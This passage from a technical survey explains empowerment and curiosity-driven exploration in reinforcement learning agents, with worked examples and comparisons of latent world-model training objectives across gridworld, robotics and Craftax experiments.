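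The distribution $\omega$ is used only to score the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026) stresses that $\omega$ does not model what anyone will do. A separate policy uses the scores as rewards and moves the agent towards high-scoring states. The agent receives the full reward there whether or not it ever uses its influence.

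*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) proves that when the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent in a corridor takes two steps, each to the left or the right. Its four possible sequences lead to only three places, because left-right and right-left both bring it back to the start. Choosing among the sequences with equal probability gives 1.5 bits of mutual information. The maximum is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which the agent reaches when it is equally likely to end in each of the three places.

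### Empowerment in the four rooms

The table gives the empowerment of a single button press in each room, with the television's pictures included in the latent state.

| Empowerment | Room A (known buttons) | Room B (unknown wiring) | Room C (random television) | Room D (television with remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 4 bits at every step |
| Value under the agent's own averaged model | 1 bit | 0 bits until the first press, then 1 | 0 bits | 4 bits at every step |

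In C the agent's actions don't affect the picture, so both entropies are 4 bits and the noisy television gives zero empowerment. With the faulty lamp, empowerment is 0.19 bits once the agent knows the wiring. That equals the information gain from the first press, but empowerment doesn't shrink with further presses, because the agent keeps the same control over the lamp.

Empowerment computed with an uncertain model can be too low, as room B shows. Its buttons work as well as those in A, but the agent doesn't know which does what. Averaged over the two possible wirings, its model predicts a 50% chance of light for either button. The outcome then seems independent of the action, so the computed empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent can compute only an approximation of its empowerment, which depends on the quality of its world model. Here the error would lead the agent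 to choose A over B, although one press in B would teach it which button does what and show that B offers just as much influence.

An agent could get round this by computing empowerment separately under each hypothesis and averaging the results, which gives 1 bit in B. It could also plan to react to what it sees. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) note in *Keep Your Options Open* that their basic measure is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Two presses fixed in advance still give it no control over the lamp's final state in B. But an agent with a closed-loop policy can press the left button, see what happens, and then choose the button that produces the result it wants. Over two presses, its empowerment is 1 bit even before it knows the wiring. This works only if its model can carry information from the first press over to the second.

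Room D shows the opposite fault. The agent already knows what every button does, so none of the curiosity rewards gives it anything there. Empowerment gives it 4 bits at every step, four times as much as the lamp in A, because it can choose among 16 pictures. The formula doesn't account for whether the pictures matter to anything else. An empowerment maximizer with access to all four rooms would settle in D, where it would earn this reward even if it never pressed a button.

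### Exact values in small worlds

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum over $\omega$ when the agent has a table of outcome probabilities for every action sequence. As *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) sets it out, the steps are:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Average the sequences' outcome distributions, weighted by these probabilities.
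3. For each sequence, compute the KL divergence of its own outcome distribution from the average.
4. Multiply the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of this divergence in bits, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the probabilities stop changing.

Sequences with distinctive results become more likely. In the corridor, left-left starts with a probability of 1/4. It leads to a place with an average probability of 1/4, so its divergence is 2 bits and its weight rises fourfold. Left-right leads to a place with an average probability of 1/2, so its weight only doubles. After rescaling, left-left and right-right each have a probability of 1/3 and the two sequences that return to the start have 1/6 each, which is already the optimum.

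This method requires too much computation for most agents. With five actions and a horizon of five steps there are 3,125 sequences, and every further step multiplies that number by five. The table of outcomes can be even larger. Mohamed and Rezende note that a black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states.

### Recovering the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende replace the table with a network called a decoder. It receives the states before and after a sequence of actions and estimates which sequence the agent took. Write $q$ for the decoder's probabilities. For any decoder,

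$$I(A;Z' \mid z) \;\ge\; H(A \mid z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid z, z')\big]$$

and the two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the agent in D presses buttons at random. A perfect decoder identifies the button from the picture, and the bound is 4 + 0 = 4 bits. A half-trained decoder that gives the correct button a probability of 1/2 yields only 4 − 1 = 3 bits. In C no decoder can do better than 1/16, so the bound is 4 − 4 = 0.

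ICM's inverse model performs the same task, but only to shape features. Here, success at the task is the reward. Training alternates between improving the decoder and shifting $\omega$ towards sequences that the decoder can identify. The method learns from real transitions and needs no world model.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment from pixels with exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which they could run in mazes with at most 400 states. The estimates closely followed the exact values, with a correlation of 1.00 in a maze of two rooms. In larger tests without any task reward, one agent walled off a corridor to stop a flow of lava, and another learned to stay away from a predator. Empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened.

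Because the formula is a lower bound, a poor decoder makes a state look less empowering than it is. The estimate is worst where the agent has practised least. The same problem arose in room B, where it affected the world model instead of the decoder.

### Linear channels in latent space

Capacity has a simple formula if the outcome is a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise. Few environments behave like this, but an agent can learn latent states that do. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, train encoders for images and for whole action sequences so that

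$$z_{t+n} = G(z_t)\,b + \eta$$

where $b$ is the encoded sequence of $n$ actions and $\eta$ is noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. A network computes the matrix $G$ from the current latent state, so the effect of an action can differ from state to state, although it is linear within each one.

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $G$ measure how strongly actions move the latent state along each of several independent directions. If the agent can spend a total power $P$ on its actions, and $p_i$ is the share it spends on direction $i$, the capacity is

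$$\max_{p_1 + p_2 + \dots \,\le\, P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\!\big(1+\sigma_i^2\, p_i\big), \qquad p_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \nu - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

with $\nu$ chosen so that the shares add up to $P$. Engineers call the solution water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the deepest parts fill first. Suppose there are two directions with $\sigma_1^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 1$. With a power of 0.5, everything goes to the stronger direction, and the capacity is $\tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 0.79$ bits. With a power of 1, the shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits. Zhao and colleagues print $\sigma_i$ in this formula without the square, but the square follows from the equivalent matrix formula in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026).

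The usual test is a pendulum with a weak motor. Its empowerment is highest when it stands upright, because gravity then helps it reach many other positions. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared a later version of their method, Latent-GCE, with two estimators that use decoders, including Mohamed and Rezende's. All three kept a ball near the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced the pendulum. It also learned from camera images to swing the pendulum up from the bottom and hold it upright.

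The result is hard to interpret as bits of influence because doubling the scale of the latent states quadruples every $\sigma_i^2$, while the assumed noise stays the same. Training therefore has to keep the scale under control. The formula also assumes equal noise in every state. On ice, a smaller $G$ can reflect the weaker effect of actions, but the formula doesn't account for the randomness the ice adds.

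### What Latent-Predictive Empowerment substitutes for a simulator

Many recent estimators calculate empowerment using skills instead of raw action sequences. A skill is a value of an extra input to the policy, such as a short vector, and each value should produce different behaviour. Empowerment is then the mutual information between the chosen skill and the state where it ends, maximised over all possible sets of skills.

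Finding that set takes a great deal of data. To score one candidate set, the agent has to try many of its skills from the same starting state, and the search may compare thousands of slightly different candidates. An earlier algorithm, Skillset Empowerment, therefore relied on a simulator that generates the resulting states. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, replace the simulator with a model that predicts only a latent vector from the starting state and a sequence of actions. Their objective is

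$$J = I(U;\hat Z) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat z \mid a) \parallel q(\hat z \mid s_n)\big)\big]$$

where $U$ is the skill, $a$ is its action sequence, $s_n$ is the real state where the sequence ended, $p$ is the latent model's prediction and $q$ is an encoder's distribution for that real state. The mutual information counts skills that lead to different predicted latents, and the agent can estimate it entirely from the model's predictions. The KL term subtracts the skills that only appear to be different, and the agent can estimate this term mostly from stored transitions.

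In the corridor, suppose there is one skill for each of the four sequences and the model assigns each skill its own latent. The mutual information term is then 2 bits. But left-right and right-left end in the same place, so an encoder that receives only this place has to split its probability between their two latents. This gives a divergence of 1 bit for each of these two skills and none for the others, so the average penalty is 0.5 bits. Subtracting it gives $J = 1.5$ bits, the correct mutual information for four equally likely sequences.

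Levy and colleagues compared their method with Skillset Empowerment using either the true simulator or a learned one. In one environment, each action also moved the agent at random to the matching spot in one of four rooms. In another, the agent moved across a coloured QR code in which every pixel changed after each action. The table gives the size, in nats, of the skill sets learned in versions of these two environments where the agent could also carry an object, and in an environment with a car in a valley.

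| Environment | Latent-Predictive Empowerment | True simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rooms | 8.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Changing QR code | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Car in a valley (no randomness) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

A value of 8.6 nats corresponds to about 5,400 distinguishable skills. The learned simulator did well only where nothing was random, because it had to model each next observation in full, including an unpredictable QR code that the latent model did not need to represent. This is good experimental evidence that empowerment can ignore noise, even noise that fills the whole image.

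The method uses open-loop skills, and Levy and colleagues say that this can make it a poor measure of influence over long periods, particularly in random environments. The search also needs a lot of parallel computation, so they kept the underlying environments simple. They tested how many skills the agent could learn from a given state, but did not reward an agent for finding more empowering states.

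### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, take that further step in larger environments. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, rests on a distinction between two quantities. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills $\pi$ achieves from a starting state $s_0$. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from there:

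$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(U; S_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

Here $S_+$ is a future state, drawn so that nearer states are more likely. Potential empowerment measures how much influence over future states is possible from a given starting state, while effective empowerment measures how much of that influence the agent can exert. The agent's learned skills therefore give a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment. These skills are closed-loop, so the agent can react to events while carrying them out.

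Each training episode uses two policies, one after the other:

1. The potential policy acts for the first 100 steps and tries to reach an empowering state.
2. The agent draws a skill at random, and the skill policy carries it out from that state for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier trains to identify the skill from the state at the switch and a later state.
4. The skill policy's reward is high when the classifier can identify the skill.
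5. The expected skill reward from a state, averaged over eight random skills, becomes the potential policy's reward for being there.

Switching policies mid-episode makes the agent practise skills from good starting positions. When Ji and colleagues instead trained the two policies in separate episodes that began at the same starting point, the skills still developed, but the potential policy no longer reliably found good positions.

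In a simulated arena, the potential policy moved a four-legged robot to the centre, away from the walls, and the skills then moved it in different directions. When only a ball's position counted towards the objective, the potential policy made the robot walk to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions. A gripper moved close to a group of cubes and stayed there until a skill made it knock them around. Agents using Latent-GCE or Mohamed and Rezende's method hardly moved in the arena and didn't reliably approach the ball. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for both baselines themselves, but their versions reproduced the earlier pendulum results.

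### Houses and survival in Craftax-Classic

The largest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie. After a billion steps without any game reward, Ji and colleagues' agent unlocked seven or eight of these achievements per episode. The best earlier result for an intrinsic reward was about 5.5.

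The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, it learned to surround itself with a "house" of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. The objective favours survival, since a dead agent can't influence anything. But when Ji and colleagues rewarded an agent only for staying alive, it didn't learn the more complex crafting, so survival alone doesn't explain the first agent's behaviour.

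The step count makes the comparison with earlier methods look more even than it is. To train its classifier, the method copies a game state and tries fresh skills from the copy. These trials add 0.9 simulated steps for every counted step, and they require an environment that the agent can duplicate, which a physical robot doesn't have.

The number of achievements is also only a loose measure of empowerment. The method uses a correction to make the skill reward a valid lower bound on empowerment, but introduces it only after the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. Leaving the correction out raised the number of achievements to more than nine, although the values no longer estimated empowerment. The game results show that this way of training produces capable behaviour, but not that more empowerment always means more achievements.

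### Choosing which variables count

In Craftax-Classic, the objective rewarded only influence over the agent's inventory. The policies received all 1,345 numbers in the observation, but the classifier received only the 12 that describe what the agent carries. Ji and colleagues restricted the classifier's input this way to keep the agent from seeking control over its health, hunger or thirst. If health were included, the agent could raise its empowerment by learning a skill for injuring itself.

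This choice explains part of the result. An agent that can increase its reward only through its inventory has an obvious reason to gather resources. The choice may also partly explain the houses, because placing a table or a plant uses up materials and so changes the inventory. The agent's survival is stronger evidence for empowerment, since its health didn't count toward the reward and mattered only because death ended its control over everything else.

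The choice is harder to get right when variables are continuous. Suppose a robot can set one joint to any of 1,000 positions that a classifier can tell apart. This ability gives it $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of empowerment, while being able to walk to any of the arena's 576 one-metre squares gives it only 9.2 bits. The robot could then get more reward from small joint movements than from walking around the arena. If measurements had unlimited precision, the reward for these small movements would have no upper limit.

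Ji and colleagues saw this happen when they used all 42 variables of the arena, including the joint angles. Their classifier followed the definition closely, always judging a skill from the state where it began. The classifier and the skills overfitted to tiny disturbances, and the estimated information was high, but the potential policy barely moved. The agent that walked to the centre used a looser version, whose classifier compared many pairs of states along each path.

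Even that version needed other restrictions. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the states that the classifier received, so that very small differences carried no information. They also limited the form of the classifier. With a more flexible classifier, the robot's estimated empowerment in the arena was higher, but the robot explored less and ended up farther from the centre. In the ball task, the agent with the flexible classifier moved the ball to 280 of the 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method.

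Designers of an empowerment objective still decide what the agent is rewarded for controlling, by picking variables, adding noise or limiting a classifier. This weakens the original ambition of a utility function that nobody would have to design for each case. Ji and colleagues themselves describe empowerment maximization as sensitive to how the agent represents the world.

### Ice, lava and the comfort zone

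If empowerment undervalues the unknown and information gain ignores danger, an agent might do better by pursuing both. Mantiuk and colleagues tested this in the gridworld where their information-seeking agent kept slipping from the ice into the lava. The agent started in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. It could reach the rest of the world by a short route over ice or a longer one over solid floor.

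Their tabular agent knew its exact position and direction and computed one-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Over 10,000 steps, the empowerment agent never died, but it also stayed where it began. The formula suggests that it stayed because moving would not have increased its empowerment. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, and on solid floor these actions always have three different results, even in front of a wall. Every familiar floor cell is therefore worth the same $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. An unfamiliar cell is worth nothing, as in room B, because the agent's model initially makes the same prediction for every action.

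Adding the two rewards together worked better than using either alone. The combined agent explored most of the world, avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there, and made more discoveries per death than the agent that sought only information. On solid floor, the two rewards support each other because what the agent learns also gives it control. On ice, the agent continues to be rewarded for learning for a while, but its reward for control stays low.

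Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with their DreamerV3 agent, which required approximations:

| Quantity | Tabular agent | Dreamer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Expected change in the transition model's predictions | KL divergence between latent posterior and prior, after the observation |
| Empowerment | Maximum over all action distributions | Mutual information for uniformly random actions |

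The Dreamer agent's information reward measures state gain, not parameter gain. Its version of empowerment can be too low because it skips the maximization over action distributions. For example, if nine of ten actions do nothing and one switches on a lamp, choosing actions uniformly at random transmits only 0.47 bits, but the agent could transmit a full bit by using the switch half the time. The two agents therefore differ in their objectives as well as their representations, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

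The Dreamer agent with empowerment alone explored its starting room but never got through the gap. The benefit of combining the rewards was less clear than it had been for the tabular agent.

In a further experiment, Dreamer agents explored without task reward and were then tested on tasks in new layouts. Agents rewarded for novelty or information gain did best in deterministic worlds. The empowerment agents in those worlds had settled in what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", far from walls and lava, where they had many paths open but took few of them. In worlds with randomly moving walls or balls, empowerment did better than either curiosity reward. An obstacle could close in on the agents at any time, so standing still no longer preserved their options. They kept moving and so saw more of the world.

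## How the choice of latent representation changes the objective

Designers often choose by hand which variables count toward an agent's empowerment. When an agent computes its reward on latent states, this choice depends largely on how the latent representation is trained, because two situations with the same latent state get the same reward. If the latent state doesn't record whether a key is on the table, no formula computed from it can reward the agent for finding out or for being able to pick up the key. The representation also depends on the data the agent collects, and the reward determines where the agent collects that data.

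### The loop between reward and data

One round of this loop has five steps:

1. The encoder and the world model turn stored observations into latent states.
2. The agent computes its intrinsic reward from those latent states.
3. The exploration policy trains on that reward and takes the agent where it expects more of it.
4. The new experience enters the store, which changes how often each object appears there and how often it moves.
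5. The encoder trains on the changed store, mostly on whatever now contributes most to the training loss.

Suppose a robot's camera images include a key that covers four pixels, each with the value 1 when the key is on the table and 0 when it is gone. The model is trained to reconstruct these images. If the latent state leaves the key out, the decoder's best prediction is the average value of those pixels. When the key is missing from one stored frame in 1,000, the resulting squared error is 4 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.004 per frame. When it is missing from half the frames, the error is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. The robot's own behaviour can therefore make encoding the key 250 times as useful for reducing reconstruction error.

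The loop helps if the latent state already records the key, even roughly. The predictors then disagree about what happens when the gripper touches the key, so the robot touches it. The store fills with frames in which the key has moved, and the encoder learns to represent the key's position more precisely. The predictors can then disagree about finer details, such as how the key slides. The results of Zarifis and colleagues fit this account. With the better reward, their robot arm pushed objects farther and its autoencoder reconstructed them better.

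If the latent state omits the key, every predictor forecasts the same next latent whether or not the key is there. Prediction error and disagreement about the key are therefore zero, and empowerment doesn't reward the ability to pick it up. With no reward for moving the key, the robot moves it only by accident, so the error from omitting it stays at 0.004. If the rest of the image contributes an error of 10, reducing that error by 0.1% lowers the total more than representing the key perfectly would. A better reward formula wouldn't break this loop, but random actions or a task that involves the key might.

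Small objects cause trouble for reconstruction in practice. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the important objects in five control tasks, for example by making the target of a reaching arm a third of its usual size. Their agent, which doesn't reconstruct images, clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks, although the two performed about equally well on 20 standard ones. Both agents had a task reward, which helps train the encoder to represent the object, but a purely curious agent has no such reward.

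### What stopped gradients block

Training adjusts a neural network's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Keller and colleagues compare 24 objectives, using a stop-gradient like the one in BYOL-Explore so that training an intrinsic reward never changes the encoder.

Keeping the curiosity predictor's loss and the agent's reward objective from training the encoder prevents two problems. If the predictor's loss trained the encoder, the latent states could collapse to a single vector. If the reward objective trained it, the encoder could raise the reward without any new experience by doubling every number in the latent state, which would quadruple the squared prediction error.

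The reward can still affect the encoder through the data the agent collects, even when no gradient passes from the reward to the encoder. If a curious agent stands in front of a television until 90% of its stored frames show the screen, the encoder trains mostly on television pictures. Stopping the gradient also does not remove noise that the latent state already contains.

Keller and colleagues compute their rewards from the memory $h_t$ alone. Noise can still affect these rewards, because each update of the memory takes in the previous stochastic state, so a random picture can enter the memory one step late. If every picture is new, the old one doesn't help to predict anything, so training neither encourages nor penalizes keeping it in the memory.

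### Three training losses and a random picture

Keller and colleagues compared three ways of training latent states. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current image. R2-Dreamer, from Morihira and colleagues, matches the latent state to the current image's embedding (the encoder's output). *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduced NE-Dreamer, which predicts the next image's embedding from earlier latent states and actions.

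The last two use the same formula. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of training data, between feature $i$ of the model's output and feature $j$ of the embedding. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when matching features agree. The second sum, which has a small weight $\alpha$, discourages different features from carrying the same information, which is why the method is called redundancy reduction. Making every feature constant doesn't lower the loss, because a constant feature doesn't correlate with anything.

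Suppose one feature of the embedding records only the picture on the random television in room C. If the latent state contains that picture, R2-Dreamer can raise the feature's correlation to 1, which reduces its contribution to the first sum to 0. NE-Dreamer would have to predict a picture that hasn't been drawn yet, so the correlation stays at 0 and the feature adds 1 to the loss whatever the latent state contains. The table applies the same reasoning to a television that holds each picture for ten steps.

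| Training loss | New picture at every step | Each picture held for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the current image | Favours keeping the picture | Favours keeping the picture |
| Match the current embedding | Favours keeping it if the embedding contains it | Favours keeping it if the embedding contains it |
| Predict the next embedding | Gives no reason to keep it | Favours keeping it if the embedding contains it |

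*VJEPA* (2026) states the contrast between the first and last rows as a proposition. If an observation consists of a predictable signal plus noise unrelated to the future, a model must encode both to minimize its reconstruction error, while a model that predicts future latents can do equally well without encoding the noise. A trained encoder may still keep the noise, however. A model trained on reconstruction may also discard it, since the penalty on unpredictable latent states can outweigh a small reconstruction error.

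### What the latent states turn out to contain

The clearest measurement comes from *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026). Its images show a geometric shape in front of frames from random videos. The agent's actions change which shape appears, its size and its colour, but its position is random at every step, like the picture in room C. Zhang and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks trained to predict a particular fact from the latent state.

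DreamerV3's latent states encoded the random position almost perfectly, as its loss suggests they should, but lost information about the shape over 15 steps of imagination. R2-Dreamer encoded the shape, size and colour poorly from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy reduction lacking a useful signal when backgrounds are random. Morihira and colleagues had suggested that their loss might be robust to moving backgrounds, but left the question to future work. This result is evidence against that suggestion, though it comes from one environment and three runs.

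StarWM reconstructs the whole image but passes only some regions to the latent state. It picks these regions by how well they help identify the agent's action and recognize consecutive frames. Its latent states dropped most of the information about a shape's position when that position was random, but kept the position when the shape followed a predictable path. An encoder can therefore learn to filter information by predictability without a task reward.

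Bredis and colleagues froze the latent states and trained a decoder to reconstruct images from them. In 3-D navigation tasks, important objects stayed visible in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer's latent states, but appeared and then faded in those from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. NE-Dreamer lost nearly all of its advantage in these tasks when it was trained to match the current embedding instead of predicting the next one, so the advantage seems to come from predicting one step ahead. The test contained no noisy television, so this is evidence about memory for objects, not about whether the latent states filter out unpredictable noise.

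Other comparisons favour latent prediction when noise is hard to predict. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) added unpredictable numbers to the observations of a simple moving point. As the noise grew, latent prediction became more robust than observation prediction. In *Contrastive World Models* (2026), Dreamer did about as well on plain backgrounds as a method without a decoder, but it made little progress when natural video played behind the task.

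Predicting the next embedding should protect an agent better from noise that changes on every frame than from distractors that change slowly. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested whether models could locate a dot against a noisy background. All the methods worked when the noise changed on every frame. When the noise stayed fixed, the models that predict latents failed, probably because a fixed background is the easiest thing in the image to predict, while reconstruction worked except at the highest noise levels. *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that recent models of this family are still very susceptible to irrelevant visual signals, which can make their latent states collapse.

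### Twenty-four objectives on the same world model

These experiments measured the contents of latent states or the scores of agents with a task. Keller and colleagues instead paired the three training losses with intrinsic rewards and asked which combinations build useful world models. They sorted the rewards into three families:

- Nine curiosity objectives reward prediction error, disagreement, novelty or learning progress.
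- Four entropy objectives reward visits to states unlike those already in memory.
- Eleven competence objectives reward outcomes that identify the agent's action or skill, and include several versions of empowerment.

In the 25 control tasks, the agents observed joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, and Keller and colleagues used only DreamerV3. In three tasks with a two-legged walker, they compared measurements with images and tried all three kinds of latent state. They also tried all three in Craftax, where the agents observed images.

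Keller and colleagues evaluated each world model in two ways. For the zero-shot test, a separate policy learned the task inside the model, using task rewards recorded during exploration. Those rewards influenced neither the model nor the agent's exploration. For the few-shot test, they discarded all the task networks, kept the model and the stored experience, and trained new task networks for 5,000 updates with the model frozen. The model then resumed training while the agent pursued the task for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax.

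Curiosity was the strongest family. In each of six settings, Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 objectives on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). With reconstruction, the four best curiosity objectives averaged 83 and the four entropy objectives averaged 65. The four best competence objectives averaged 53 with next-embedding prediction. Selecting the best four raises curiosity's average a little relative to entropy's, because there were only four entropy objectives. Selection can't explain competence's low average, since those four were also the best of eleven.

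Competence objectives did particularly badly when agents learned from images. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information estimates scale poorly to such large observations. Their versions of empowerment also looked only one step ahead, and two of them didn't search for the best distribution over actions. Ji and colleagues' empowerment agent did well in the same game, but it used long-lasting skills, counted only the inventory and trained for a billion steps. The weak results are therefore better evidence about low-compute empowerment estimates on image latents than about empowerment in general.

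Reconstruction worked best with curiosity and entropy in Craftax, but it wasn't best everywhere. R2-Dreamer supported strong transfer between walker tasks when the agent observed measurements. Reconstruction's advantage in Craftax may also reflect which two alternatives Keller and colleagues chose to compare it with. In the original Crafter game, *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched Dreamer's performance without reconstruction by predicting a continuous, deterministic representation. Its agent had a task reward, so nobody knows yet whether its latent states would suit an agent driven by curiosity.

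### Never Give Up

The pretrained agent that scored 15.8 in Craftax, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch, had explored with an objective called Never Give Up. Its reward multiplies two kinds of novelty. The first is novelty within the episode, based on a state's distance from its ten nearest neighbours among earlier states, using features that identify the agent's actions. Random network distillation measures the second, novelty over the agent's lifetime, up to a fixed limit.

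Keller and colleagues suggest that this gives the agent a memory on two timescales, which suits a game where one achievement depends on earlier ones. But in their version, the first memory covers only the current 15-step imagined rollout, and an agent may gather wood hundreds of steps before needing it. The two factors clearly work well together, but the memory explanation still needs to be tested by varying the length of the first memory.

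The pretrained agent's sixfold reduction in task steps doesn't include the five million steps it took exploring beforehand. Pretraining therefore reduces the total effort of collecting experience only if the same model is used for several tasks, or if steps with a task reward are much harder to collect than steps without one.

In Craftax, training the task networks inside the frozen model for 50,000 updates instead of 5,000 improved the zero-shot score but made later adaptation worse. With 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped improving and adaptation got significantly worse. Keller and colleagues think the model predicted familiar situations accurately but the transitions needed for further progress poorly, so longer training made the policy more specialized to what the model already covered.

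### Simple rewards in worlds without a television

Several of the 24 objectives extend others, so each can be compared with those it is related to. The table shows how much pretraining improved the few-shot score over training from scratch, as a percentage of a fully task-trained agent's score. Each number is an average over nine settings: the walker with measurements, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three kinds of latent state.

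| Simple version | Gain | More elaborate versions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the model's own latent state | 17.7% | ICM | 12.8% |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | MAX | 18.0% |
| | | Conditional Information Gain | 10.7% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| APT | −1.7% | Proto-RL | 25.8% |

The simple version did better in the first two groups, but not in the other two. The elaborate versions that did better there include Proto-RL, which learns its own features for measuring distance between states and had the largest average gain of all the methods listed. The results don't show that simpler methods are better in general, and Keller and colleagues warn that differences in features and settings prevent such a conclusion. They also had to adapt the methods. MAX ran with smaller networks than its inventors used, and C-TeC,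 whose reward concerns distant future states, could only use states up to the end of each rollout.

A more important limitation is that none of these environments contains a noisy television. The walker's physics is predictable. Craftax has creatures that move at random, but they take up a small part of the image, and the agent has good reason to track them. ICM, C-TeC and Conditional Information Gain resisted noise in earlier tests with random pixels or colours, but there is no equivalent test here.

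In theory, simple rewards should do well in environments without noise, because expected surprisal there equals information gain. A well-trained agent that seeks surprise is therefore already seeking information. A method designed to remove noise has nothing to remove, and its approximations can only add errors. The comparison is good evidence for plain curiosity in noise-free environments, but it doesn't test the claims of robustness to noise.

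Noise could change the order a lot. Only Conditional Information Gain and plain disagreement kept working in the noisy gridworlds of Joseph and colleagues. Never Give Up would be especially at risk, because its lifetime novelty comes from random network distillation and its action-identifying features wouldn't filter out a television with a remote control. An experiment could test this by adding televisions with and without a remote control to Keller's nine settings and recording how long each agent watches them.

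### What empowerment leads a representation to keep

Reconstruction and prediction both train the latent state on observations, whatever the agent can do about them. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study a representation that comes from empowerment itself. They write the decoder that identifies a skill $u$ from its starting state $s_0$ and a later state $s_+$ as

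$$q\big(u \mid \phi(s_0), \psi(s_+)\big)$$

and treat $\phi$ and $\psi$ as two representations. The forward representation $\phi$ groups states from which the agent can bring about the same futures. The backward representation $\psi$ groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. Suppose a door is locked or open at random when the agent arrives. Both situations have the same backward representation, because the same actions lead to them, but only the open door lets the agent continue, so their forward representations differ.

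The main theorem divides the state into three parts. The agent can influence $y$. It can't influence $w$, but $w$ affects what happens to $y$. The last part, $e$, is beyond its influence and affects nothing else:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = p(y' \mid y,w,a)\; p(w' \mid w)\; p(e' \mid e)$$

The picture in room C belongs to $e$, while the moving walls that Mantiuk's Dreamer agent fixated on belong to $w$ because they determine where the agent can go.

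Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one set of skills with maximum empowerment ignores $e$ completely. The future of $e$ is the same whichever skill the agent uses, so it carries no information about the skill. Reacting to $e$ doesn't help either, because for any skill that does so, some other skill reaches $y$ and $w$ just as distinguishably without looking at $e$. Write $x$ for $y$ and $w$ together. If all the skills ignore $e$, a perfect decoder computes

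$$q(u \mid s_0,s_+) = \frac{p(u)\,p(x_+ \mid x_0,u)\,p(e_+ \mid e_0)}{\sum_{u'} p(u')\,p(x_+ \mid x_0,u')\,p(e_+ \mid e_0)}$$

The factor for $e$ cancels, and the decoder has no use for the television picture.

The theorem doesn't exclude other optimal skills that react to $e$. For example, an agent might turn left after some pictures and right after others, and the picture would then help to reveal the skill. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore add three conditions under which both representations ignore $e$. Among equally good policies, the agent must choose those whose actions depend least on the state. The representations must contain only what the decoder needs, and the noise must be able to reach any of its values from any other.

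Bastankhah and colleagues also tested AC-State, which trains an encoder to predict the first action on the way from one state to a later one. They trained it in a maze with one added noise variable, using data from policies that reacted to the noise to different degrees. The encoder largely ignored the noise when the actions were 95% independent of it, but recorded more of it at 60% and more still at 20%. The environment and training loss were the same each time, so the difference came from the agent's behaviour, which can still affect the encoder through its training data when gradients are stopped.

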